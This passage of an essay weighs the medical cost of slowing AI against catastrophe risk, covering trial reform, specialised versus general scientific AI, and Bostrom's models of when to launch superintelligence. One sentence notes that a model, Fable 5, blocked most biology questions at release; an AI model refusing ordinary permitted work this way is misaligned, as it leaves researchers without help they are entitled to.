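Regulators made several other changes in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, and promised to decide on those drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. In early 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, backed by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. Britain set a goal of opening trials within 150 days, down from more than 250, and its new rules combining ethical and regulatory reviews took effect in April 2026. The European Union has required all trials to use a single application system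 since January 2025, and in December 2025 negotiators agreed to cut the EMA's assessment of new medicines from 210 days to 180.

| Reform | Step it shortens | Time saved | Safety given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying the regulator of early trials | Start of phase 1 | Trials begin up to twice as fast | A second review before the first dose |
| Britain's target for opening trials | Start of any trial | About 100 days | Little, if reviewers do the same checks side by side |
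| Bone density as a surrogate | Phase 3 | One to three years | Certainty that patients have fewer fractures |
| One main trial instead of two | Phase 3 | Little, if the two would have run together | Protection against a lucky result |
| FDA priority vouchers | Regulator's decision | Eight to eleven months | Time for reviewers to find problems |

Requiring one main trial instead of two may do more to free up places for patients in trials than to save time. If each trial needs 1,000 patients, a company now needs 1,000 instead of 2,000, and another drug's trial can enroll the other 1,000. But relying on one trial raises the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck, its chance of passing two is one in 1,600. The FDA's demand for other evidence should reduce the risk, but how much depends on how strictly reviewers apply it.

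None of these reforms shortens a ten-year process to one year. The vouchers save the most time at the approval stage, but only a few drugs get them. Companies also cause some of the delay. *12 articles including 4 podcasts*, a reading list on clinical trials, summarises a former FDA employee's view that trials are expensive because companies design each one from scratch, and that the companies' caution isn't only a response to regulation.

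### Teslo and Amodei on one-year trials

If Amodei is right that very effective drugs need only about a year of trials, many of these reforms are unnecessary. When he repeated the idea in an interview, Teslo replied that he had confused how often trials succeed with how long they take. Her example is osteoporosis, for which researchers have a very good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, because the trials are so long and expensive.

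She is right that a high success rate did not bring short trials, but a drug that works much better than today's would need a smaller trial. Suppose 2 percent of untreated patients break a bone each year. Researchers would need to follow about 14,500 people for a year to show reliably that a drug prevents 30 percent of those fractures, but only about 1,000 if it prevented all of them. Amodei's forecast depends on drugs that work that well, which are much rarer than drugs that merely pass their trials.

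Even then, researchers would have to wait to learn whether the benefit lasted and whether side effects appeared later. Teslo adds that trials of ageing would need to follow many people for decades unless someone finds a good surrogate endpoint. Better AI could help find one, but the history of bone density as an endpoint suggests that agreeing on it could take years.

### Reform as a substitute for faster AI

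In the middle estimate, new AI makes research twice as fast, so a one-year slowdown delays each advance by six months. With a pass-through of 0.6, patients lose as much as they would from a delay of about three and a half months. Reforms that brought every new treatment to patients four months sooner would more than make up for that loss. Britain's target alone would save nearly that much time if every country met it.

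Reform would have to save about a week with the low values and eleven months with the high ones. Saving eleven months is ambitious but far from impossible, because the gaps between trials add up to more than a year. A ten-year slowdown would be much harder to offset, since reform would have to save three years with the middle values and nine with the high ones.

Reform would also save lives without making AI more dangerous, and it would help with drugs already in trials. Someone willing to risk catastrophe to get cures sooner should be at least as eager to remove three months of paperwork. If a politician opposes slowing AI for patients' sake but shows no interest in trial reform, it is reasonable to doubt that patients are the real concern.

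Even if that suspicion about the politician is right, it does not change the number of deaths. In the earlier example, scientists discover a drug in 2030 and patients get it in 2038, after eight years of trials. If reform cuts the trials to six years, patients get it in 2036. If a slowdown also delays the discovery by a year, they get it in 2037. That is sooner than before the reform, but they still wait a year longer because of the slowdown. If the government could have had both reform and faster AI, the time saved by reform does not cancel the year lost to the slowdown.

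Reform prevents the loss from slowing AI only when it gives patients a cure at least as good as the one AI would have found. A company may have shelved a good osteoporosis drug because it could not afford the trial. If a cheaper trial brings that drug to patients, and AI would have found nothing better, delaying AI does not harm those patients.

Something similar could happen across medicine if reform and AI solve the same problem. Suppose better data from small, early trials made human researchers 1.5 times as fast as they are today, while new AI would make research twice as fast as today with or without those data. After reform, the AI would speed up research by only a third, and a one-year AI slowdown would delay each advance by three months instead of six.

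### Reform as a reason to want faster AI

Reform may be more likely to increase the delay from slowing AI than to reduce it. Teslo thinks that AI will not reliably predict which drugs work until developers can train it on much more data from people, which comes from trials. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, an earlier essay, she describes trials as a source of discoveries that researchers should use to design the next drugs. If she is right, reform would make AI more useful, so slowing it would delay more cures.

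Reform also matters if good drugs are waiting for trials, and there are signs that trial capacity is short. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that trials take over a third longer than they did a decade ago and that more than half of trial sites are short of capacity. There are also plenty of drugs to test. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that companies had 22,940 in development at the start of 2026, 3.9 percent fewer than a year before, partly because the data were collected differently.

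Suppose enough drugs are waiting to fill every trial place, and new AI raises the share of drugs that succeed from 7 to 14 percent. The table shows the number of new drugs a year with and without a reform that doubles the number of trial places.

| | 100 trial places | 200 trial places |
|---|---|---|
| Present AI | 7 | 14 |
| New AI | 14 | 28 |

Supporters of a slowdown can point out that reform alone gives patients 14 drugs a year, as many as new AI would without reform, while opponents can point out that delaying the AI by a year means 7 fewer drugs without reform and 14 fewer with it. The two sides disagree about what would happen to trials if nobody slowed AI down.

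Britain's new rules and the FDA's vouchers already exist, so patients will benefit from them whether or not AI slows down. They therefore cannot count in favour of a slowdown. If they clear part of the queue, they are a reason to use a higher pass-through, perhaps 0.7 instead of 0.6. But if legislators would pass a trial reform only as part of a deal that also slows AI, the lives it saves count in favour of the slowdown, multiplied by the chance that the reform works.

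The timing of a reform matters too. New trial sites need staff, and a surrogate endpoint may take a decade to gain acceptance. If AI produced many good drugs at once next year, many would have to wait. If it produced them two years later, and governments had spent that time training trial staff and collecting patient data, fewer would have to wait, so patients would lose less than two years. But a slowdown wouldn't make governments do that work, and they gave up much of the extra speed they had gained during the pandemic.

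## Checking whether specialised scientific AI could deliver the cures

Trial reform only helps patients get drugs that someone has discovered. Some people who want to slow general AI would therefore not slow specialised scientific AI, so that researchers could keep using and improving it. If those tools can do most of what medicine needs, slowing general AI would lead to few extra deaths.

### The case for "tool AI"

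Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes this case at length in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He wants the world to "close the gates" to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) but keep building other kinds of AI. He is most worried about systems that combine high capability, generality and the ability to act on their own. He calls the rest "tool AI". It includes both narrow systems, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and general systems that do not exceed human ability. Tool AI is therefore a much wider category than specialised scientific AI.

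*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human*, claims that tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". To speed up medicine, he would give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools instead of building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He admits that people would then wait longer for "the cure to all diseases", and calls this "a real cost".

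He adds that if some great benefit can come only from AGI, people can wait until someone can build it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefit. Whether that is true depends on how long they wait. At present death rates, deaths over ten years equal about 7.6 percent of the world's population.

Emilia Javorsky, the physician at the same institute who disputes that superintelligence can cure cancer, told the Center for Humane Technology that medical progress comes from scientists who build a model for one problem from carefully selected data, not from ChatGPT. Her examples are software that detects breast cancer in mammograms, predicts whether a new compound will be toxic, or helps surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her view that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives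 hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

### How the specialised systems work

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what can bind to it. AlphaFold compares the chain with related proteins. If two amino acids tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the protein folds, and many such clues together reveal the shape. DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. The archive has grown from 7 structures in 1971 to more than 250,000 now, according to *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026). In a blind test, AlphaFold was nearly as accurate as experiments.

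Protein language models learn from amino acid chains alone. During training, a program hides some of the amino acids in a protein, the model predicts them from the rest, and the program adjusts the model to reduce its errors. After training on millions of proteins, the model can estimate how plausible any chain is. A mutation that makes a chain much less plausible is more likely to damage the protein, so researchers can use these estimates to judge untested mutations. Some models can also generate new proteins. One of them, ESM3, produced a fluorescent protein very different from known natural ones. Genome language models such as Evo 2 apply the same idea to DNA.

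Cai and colleagues point out that these models do not represent the physical forces that fold a protein. In a benchmark of more than 200 experiments, scores from models not trained on such data matched the measured effects of mutations only moderately well.

AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, predicts what a change in DNA does inside a cell. It is especially useful for DNA that does not code for proteins, where more than 98 percent of human genetic variation lies. It takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene would be in a particular type of cell. A researcher runs it on the normal sequence, then on the altered one, and compares the results.

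*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best rival models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of DNA changes. The model correctly predicted that certain mutations from patients with leukaemia make a nearby cancer gene more active. The researchers all work for Google DeepMind, but they also report that the model underestimates the effect of DNA switches very far from a gene. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* explains that AlphaGenome does not predict whether a change causes disease, so researchers need other evidence for that.

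Systems that look for antibiotics work more simply. Researchers at MIT first had to test about 2,300 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* to get the data to train a model. They then used the model to search thousands of other compounds for ones likely to stop bacteria growing. In 2020 they announced that one of these, halicin, killed several drug-resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice.

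### What AlphaFold has done for medicine

AlphaFold is the best evidence of how far an excellent specialised tool can take medicine in five years, because researchers have been able to look up its predictions since July 2021. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent, relative to proteins that already had one. But they found no evidence so far that companies or laboratories have begun early drug development on the proteins that previously had no known structure.

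Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found more favourable results. Researchers who used AlphaFold were 9.3 percent more likely to publish work related to disease, and papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Google DeepMind (2025) reports from the same evaluation that users submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, but Innovation Growth Lab controlled the method.

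Hill and Stein, however, found that the overall rate at which scientists solve structures by experiment has hardly changed. Both results could be right if the scientists who adopted AlphaFold were already more productive than their colleagues, but then AlphaFold would deserve less credit for their output. Much work also remains between a citation in a clinical article and a treatment.

Dave Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, said predicting protein structures is "one maybe 1,000th" of the problems in drug discovery (Fortune, 2026). His company uses AlphaFold, and he wants additional narrow models for the other problems because he thinks biology does not follow consistent rules the way language does.

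Building specialised AI to find cures may be harder than building AlphaFold. DeepMind had a huge archive of clean examples, it knew exactly what the answer should look like, and scientists could check the results, as Transformer explains. Nobody has a comparable archive for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers cannot follow individual cells as a tumour evolves, because measuring what is in a cell kills it. But a general model would lack the same data, so the lack of data is not a reason to prefer one.

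### What general ability might add

A specialised tool is built for one kind of question, and someone still has to decide what to ask. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but not whether blocking that protein would help a patient with Alzheimer's disease. Two recent studies first used statistical methods to find promising genes or DNA changes, then ran AlphaGenome on those. *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome* examined colorectal cancer, and *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* examined an inflammatory disease of the spine.

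People who expect general AI to transform medicine think it could do that earlier work too. It might find that a discovery in immunology explains a puzzle in heart disease, propose a cause, and plan the experiment to test it. Amodei's "virtual biologist" is such a system. A collection of narrow tools would do the same job only if people connected the results from each, and the number of people who understand several fields well is limited.

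General models already do some of this. Cai and colleagues describe agents, built on models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can plan an analysis, write and run the code, call a specialised model and check the results. In the Virtual Lab project, agents acting as a lead scientist and several specialists designed nanobodies, which are small proteins related to antibodies. The agents refined the designs with AlphaFold and a protein language model. Slowing general AI would leave those two tools available but delay better agents to run them.

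However, finding a good hypothesis does not always require a general model. Insilico chose the target for its lung drug, rentosertib, with a system built for drug discovery. Current AI agents also often fail at realistic analyses. Cai and colleagues describe one that had to identify the gene through which a DNA change affects cholesterol. It named the right gene but made two errors that a biologist who checked only the gene's name would have missed. It cited AlphaGenome's score as evidence, although AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher, and it got the direction of the effect wrong.

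Supporters can fairly reply that better general models would make fewer such errors, and that a slowdown would delay those models. But better reasoning cannot supply facts that nobody has measured, so a more capable agent would help most where the data already exist or where it can order new experiments.

### Tests of general and specialised models

Few studies compare general and specialised models directly, and their results conflict. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a review, concludes that general models are good at flexible reasoning and summarising, but specialised models are clearly better at predicting protein structure, modelling gene activity and aligning sequences. It warns that the underlying studies used different tasks and scoring. They also used old general models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Such tests date quickly. *LiveProteinBench* (2025) compared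 protein models with newer general ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their developers have since replaced those too.

Cai and colleagues report results on two tasks for BioReason, a system that joins a general language model to a DNA model. The first task was to name the disease a DNA change causes, given a description in words of the gene and its role. The language model alone was right 90 percent of the time, and adding a DNA model made little difference. The second task was to judge whether a change in a DNA sequence was harmful. The language model alone was right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing if half the changes were harmful, and adding the DNA model Evo 2 raised accuracy to 80 percent. The general model did well when scientists had already written down the relevant knowledge, but it needed the specialised model to interpret raw DNA.

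*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) offers the best evidence against relying on specialised models. It compares a very large general model with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on the same biological information. The general model scored 78.14 on predicting protein fluorescence, against 2.57, and 72.70 on a test of protein function, against 19.79. The general model's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they had rewritten the data in more fluent language for their own model. The score of 2.57 also suggests that the specialised model was weak, and the comparison doesn't show how a general model would perform against AlphaFold. Still, the result suggests that a larger general model can sometimes get much more out of the same biological data.

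AlphaGenome makes the line between general and specialised AI less clear. Avsec and colleagues found that training it on many kinds of genetic data generally worked better than training it on one. Breadth can therefore help within biology, but a model can have this breadth without being able to write software or break into computers.

For now, the best results often come from using a general model together with specialised ones. Slowing only general AI would therefore probably lose some of the medical benefit, but not all of it.

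### How much an exemption would save

The size of that part depends on how much general AI would speed up the work that specialised tools cannot do. Suppose the research behind a treatment takes five years, and new specialised tools would do two years of that work ten times as fast. New general AI would speed up the other three years of work, either tenfold or by a quarter. The table shows how much a one-year slowdown would delay the discovery, assuming both kinds of work happen at the same time.

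| Effect of general AI on the other work | Delay if the slowdown covers all new AI | Delay if specialised tools are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as fast | 11 months | 10 months |
| A quarter faster | 6 months | 2 months |

If general AI would make the rest of the work ten times as fast, exempting specialised tools shortens the delay by only about a month, so someone who believes in Amodei's compressed century has little reason to be reassured by the exemption. If general AI would make that work only a quarter faster, the exemption removes most of the delay, and Aguirre's view that people "may lose surprisingly little" looks reasonable.

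The lower row is close to the middle estimate, in which new AI makes research about twice as fast. In that estimate, a one-year slowdown led to about 3.7 million more deaths. Exempting specialised tools would reduce that to about 1.4 million. But the split between two years and three is invented, and the figure would be lower if specialised tools could do more of the work.

### Shared chips, money and people

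An exemption might also fail to protect the tools, because general and specialised AI use many of the same resources. Fortune (2025) reported that the US Department of Energy plans to build two AI supercomputers with the chip company AMD for research on fusion, national defence and cancer. A law that limited chip production or the size of data centres could affect such machines, even if it never mentioned medicine. Limiting only the training of general models would not affect them, and might free up chips for scientists.

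The effect on funding is just as uncertain. Javorsky contrasts the more than $540 billion that companies are expected to spend on building advanced AI in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. She also says that venture funding for biotech is at a ten-year low, and fears that money for superintelligence comes at the expense of research that would help patients sooner. But investors who stopped paying for data centres would not necessarily fund cancer research instead.

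Javorsky also says that small companies and universities build the medical tools she praises. That may be true of her examples, but Google DeepMind built AlphaFold and AlphaGenome, and it also develops some of the most capable general models. If a slowdown reduced its income, the company might cut its science teams, or it might equally move people from general models to biology, as Aguirre expects companies to do.

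Biologists have also borrowed many of their methods from general AI. The protein model ESM2 uses the Transformer, a design that computer scientists first developed to translate languages. If fewer people worked on general models, biologists might have fewer new methods to borrow.

Governments could offset some of these losses. Aguirre proposes a national programme of investment in AI for science, involving the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The programme could do more for patients than an exemption alone if it paid for the measurements that biology lacks. Fortune describes data as the real bottleneck in using AI against cancer, and companies have less reason to pay for data their competitors could also use.

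An exemption should not cover every biological model unconditionally, because some could help people cause harm as well as cure disease, even without general abilities. Aguirre accepts that tools are not inherently safe and wants strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers release publicly, since users can probably remove the safeguards. Evo 2's developers kept its training data free of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Precautions like this may make a tool slightly less useful for medicine, but they allow research to continue.

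### Models that already exist

Researchers could also get more out of the general models they would keep during a slowdown. Aguirre thinks people have "only scratched the surface" of what current systems can do.

There is some evidence that using existing models better can improve results. Paper2Agent turns the code behind a scientific paper into tools that an agent can use. Cai and colleagues report that its version of AlphaGenome did better than general agents, and conclude that the way researchers package a model matters. Software developers have also agreed on a standard way to connect general models to databases and programs, and have written instructions that agents can load for particular tasks. Biologists could continue this work throughout a slowdown.

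Suppose that better use of present models makes research 1.25 times as fast as today, while the next models would make it twice as fast. A one-year slowdown would then delay each advance by four and a half months, rather than the six months expected if research stayed at today's speed during the slowdown. But if the same improvements would also speed up research with the next models by the same proportion, the delay would still be six months. Treatments found through better use of present models do not count in favour of a slowdown, and neither do trial reforms already under way.

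Existing models are a better substitute for new ones in a short slowdown than in a long one. Laboratories may need a year or two to learn to use the models they have, but after ten years they would probably have found most of the easy gains. Models that block most questions about biology, as Fable 5 did at its release, are a poor substitute in either case.

### Reading a proposal

These questions help to show how much of AI's medical benefit a proposal would delay:

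- What does it exempt? An exemption for "medical AI" could let a company train a powerful general model and call it medical. An exemption for systems with only one task could leave out combinations of biological and language models such as BioReason. It's best to look for a definition based on what a system can do, with separate safety rules for risky biological models.
- Where is the compute threshold? Many rules apply only above a certain amount of computing used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general model is presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. ESM3, one of the largest protein models, used about 10²⁴, so the same threshold in a slowdown would not affect it. But President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, had a reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general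 one. ESM3 is above that.
- Can researchers keep using existing general models? They may also need to train them further on their own data or connect them to new tools. A ban on all further training could prevent a hospital from adapting a model that it is still allowed to run.
- Does it restrict chips or data centres as well as training? If so, check whether scientists get a guaranteed share of the computing that remains, because large AI companies can usually outbid a university for it.

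## Comparing delayed cures with the risk of catastrophe

Trial reform and exemptions for scientific tools can reduce the deaths that a slowdown causes, but they rarely prevent all of them. Supporters of a slowdown accept some deaths because they think extra time would lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The simplest way to compare the harm from delay with the reduction in risk is to measure both in deaths.

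About 8.2 billion people are alive now, so lowering catastrophe risk by one percentage point prevents 82 million deaths on average. Dividing the deaths from a one-year slowdown by 8.2 billion gives the reduction in risk needed to offset them.

| What AI would do for medicine | Deaths from a one-year slowdown | Fall in catastrophe risk that offsets them |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 125,000 | 0.0015 percentage points |
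| Middle estimate | 3.7 million | 0.045 points |
| High estimate | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| Cure for ageing, with a pass-through of 1 | 57 million | 0.70 points |

Every row of the table supports Barnett's view that a one-year delay is worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk by only one point, and whether he is right depends on the row. If AI would cure ageing, he is right, because a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about seven points to be worth accepting. He is also right on the high estimate, which requires a cut of nearly four points. On the middle estimate he is wrong, because a cut of less than half a point would be enough.

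These figures are based on the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. If we also counted future generations, a smaller fall in risk would usually be enough to justify a slowdown. A slowdown is hardest to justify in the last row, which is the case Bostrom studies in his 2026 paper.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom objects to comparing developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient might die during surgery, but will die before long without it.

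His first model, the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, sets the present average of 40 remaining years against 1,400 if all goes well and immediate death if it goes badly. If *R* is the probability that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *R*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *R* below about 97 percent. If success would give people only 60 more years of life, compared with 40 without it, the limit would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom also considers that life after launch could be better, not just longer. If each year were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would be 67 percent.

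The 97 percent figure is the risk at which an immediate launch and a permanent ban give the same life expectancy, so it is relevant to the ban that Sanders and Casar propose. It doesn't apply to a two-year pause, because people can still have the 1,400 years after the pause.

*R* is the chance of extinction, which is not quite the same as the chance of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Bostrom points out that such a system might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher. Commenters on the paper countered that a superintelligence could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. The model leaves out that outcome, and including it would lower the tolerable chance.

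### When waiting pays

The surgery comparison is more useful if the patient can wait for a better surgeon. Waiting makes the operation safer, but the patient may die before it takes place.

Suppose the risk falls by *f* over the next year, and the mortality hazard is *m*. If the launch happens today, a share 1 − *R* of people can expect to reach the long life that follows. If it happens in a year, the share is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *R* + *f*). The length of that life multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. Leaving out the tiny product of *m* and *f*, waiting pays when

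*f* ÷ (1 − *R*) > *m*.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in catastrophe risk, divided by the chance of success, exceeds the yearly risk of dying. This rule leaves out the value of the year people live before the launch, which is small compared with 1,400 years.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by 2 points a year, waiting a year raises the chance of avoiding it from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. Bostrom's annual risk of death is also 2.5 percent (1 divided by 40), so the gain and the loss from waiting roughly cancel out. Out of 1,000 people, an expected 800 would benefit from a launch today. If the launch comes a year later, 25 have died and the other 975 each have an 82 percent chance of benefiting, so the expected number is again about 800.

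Bostrom includes the years before launch and assumes that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at *R*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*R*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is the hazard before launch and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For a starting risk of 20 percent and a tenth of the remaining risk removed each year, *r* is 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months.

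A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait, but faster safety progress can justify either a longer or a shorter one. With a starting risk of 50 percent, if research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the delay. If research removes 10 percent each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it removes 90 percent, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

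That last result explains the most alarming entries in his tables. Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, notes that in some cases the recommendation is to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk of doom. In the basic model this happens when safety research achieves nothing, so waiting is useless and the only alternative to launching at that risk is never launching. Anyone who quotes the 95 percent figure should also mention this assumption about research.

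The table of waiting times also seems to contain an error. When research lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, the table gives 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80 and 95 percent, but the formula gives about 31 years for 95 percent. The error doesn't affect his conclusions.

One commenter raised a more serious worry, that the advice might never lead to a launch. If the best choice today is to wait three years, people who repeat the calculation next year might again find that they should wait three years. In this model, the risk falls during that year, so the new calculation would give two years. The worry would be justified if safety research stalled but people kept expecting it to resume.

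### Actual death rates

A constant 2.5 percent annual risk of death gives an average remaining life of 40 years, but it puts far too many deaths in the early years. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, compared with a real number of about 62 million, or 0.76 percent of the population. Over ten years, it implies that 22 percent of people would die. United Nations projections imply about 8 percent, including some deaths of people not yet born.

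Bostrom's average of 40 years of remaining life is reasonable, but he gets the timing of the deaths wrong. He applies the same average risk of death to every year, which makes the next few years look more than three times as deadly as they are. Half the world's people are younger than about 31, and most of them face little risk of death until they are old, decades from now.

Using actual death rates changes the answer for the example in which a year's wait lowers the risk from 20 to 18 percent. About 992 of the 1,000 people are still alive when the launch comes a year later, and 82 percent of them, or 814, would be expected to survive it. That is 14 more than the 800 expected to survive an immediate launch. To justify the year's wait, the risk has to fall by only 0.6 points instead of 2.

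Putting 0.76 percent into Bostrom's formula raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. This overcorrects, because people alive today will get older. The projected deaths imply that about 1 percent of them will die each year by the mid-2030s and about 1.4 percent by 2050, so each further year of a long pause leads to more deaths than the year before. Allowing for this shortens the best wait in the example to about nine years.

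Long trials also make the delay slightly more harmful. If treatments reach patients ten years after launch, a one-year delay makes people wait an extra year in the 2030s, when their annual risk of death is nearer 1 percent.

Bostrom never mentions the gap between his hazard and actual death rates, and commenters focused on his ethics and on the 1,400 years. He does test other hazards in a later model. In one test the hazard drops to 1 in 1,400 when the new AI becomes available, and in another it doubles to 1 in 20. If the AI is available now and its risk is 50 percent, the first change lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, and the second leaves it at 1.3. But he is testing how mortality might change later, not correcting the starting figure.

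### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many economists give less weight to benefits that come later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life ten years from now counts for about three-quarters of a year today. An expected 1,400 years of life is then worth 33 undiscounted years, and Bostrom's 40 years is worth 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is still better than never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

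Discounting makes waiting more attractive if launch only makes life longer. If launch also makes life better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. For example, when each year after launch is twice as good and the starting risk is 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 6.7 years to 5.7.

Bostrom adds these considerations one at a time. The table shows his results when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

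| What the model includes | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, and life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Both, and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even if life after launch were infinitely good, launching at once would not always be justified. With 3 percent discounting and the same rate of safety progress, waiting is better whenever the risk of catastrophe is above about 34 percent. The better life after launch would be, the more it matters both to live until the launch and to avoid a catastrophic one.

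People may be risk-averse about their lifespan because a second 40 years of life is worth less to them than the first 40. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure he bases on research into people's choices about health. Under this assumption, people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which fits his observation that few would accept it.

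But under the same assumption, someone with 40 years left should accept the coin flip for a prize of about 102 years. I doubt most people would, which suggests the assumption builds in too little caution for a choice this large. Researchers have mostly asked people about ordinary lifespans, and there is no evidence on how they would value living for centuries.

Even with risk aversion, people in the model take large risks. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21 percent chance that everyone dies. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, they wait 4.4 years and launch with a 48 percent chance. Part of the reason is again the high hazard, which makes the losses from further waiting look very large.

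### A short pause once the system exists

So far, safety research has progressed at the same rate every year. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once AGI existed, because researchers could study the dangerous system itself. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI.

He calls the time before AGI Phase 1, and any deliberate pause between building AGI and using it widely Phase 2. In his examples, research in Phase 2 reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. A 50 percent risk would fall to 35 percent in under four months and to 26 percent after 1.3 years. At the 5 percent rate, reaching 20 percent would take another five years.

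The best pause often ends when one of these rates drops. The table shows the best pause if AGI existed today and the five-year rate were 5 percent. The middle column gives Bostrom's results, which account for discounting, better lives and risk aversion. The simple rule with a hazard of 2.5 percent happens to give the same results. The last column applies that rule to actual death rates, which rise with age.

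| Risk when AGI first exists | Best pause, 2.5% hazard | Best pause, actual death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.2 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | About 7 years |

Using the correct death rates strengthens the case for some pause at this stage. The pause stays fairly short for catastrophe risks up to 20 percent, as long as progress slows after the first year or so. At a 50 percent risk, the correction adds five years to the pause.

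Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before using it fully. When his model also lets people shorten Phase 1, doing so is often best. In one scenario, if AGI is normally five years away and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

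This part of the advice depends much more on the assumptions. In that scenario, hurrying leads to a launch after 1.3 years with a 26 percent risk. Taking the normal five years and then pausing for 1.3 leads to a launch after 6.3 years with a 20 percent risk. With an annual death rate of 2.5 percent and no discounting, 715 of every 1,000 people reach the long life under the hurried plan, compared with 682 under the slower one. At actual death rates, the slower plan is better, with 757 people reaching it compared with 731. If the starting risk is 20 percent, hurrying is still slightly better.

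The advice also assumes that companies can pause at the end of Phase 1. Bostrom accepts that a leading company could use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, but notes that such leads now last only a few months. A plan that depends on a 1.3-year pause needs either a larger lead or an agreement among the leading companies. Without either, hurrying through Phase 1 could reduce the time for safety work and leave no pause afterward.

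### Testing before launch

People will not know the true risk when AGI arrives, so Bostrom adds tests. In this version the risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of its risk. The probability that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. After each result, they decide whether to launch or keep working.

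The tests can distinguish a system with a 99 percent risk, which nearly always fails, from one with a 1 percent risk, which nearly always passes, but they are poor at finer distinctions. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times out of ten, so a single pass gives researchers little evidence about which one they have built.

Tests can make the average wait longer or shorter. In one scenario, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years. With tests, the average wait falls to 4.2 years, because researchers can launch safer systems early. They launch a system that began with a 1 percent risk after 1.6 years on average, and one that began with a 99 percent risk after 6.1 years. In another scenario, tests raise the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent.

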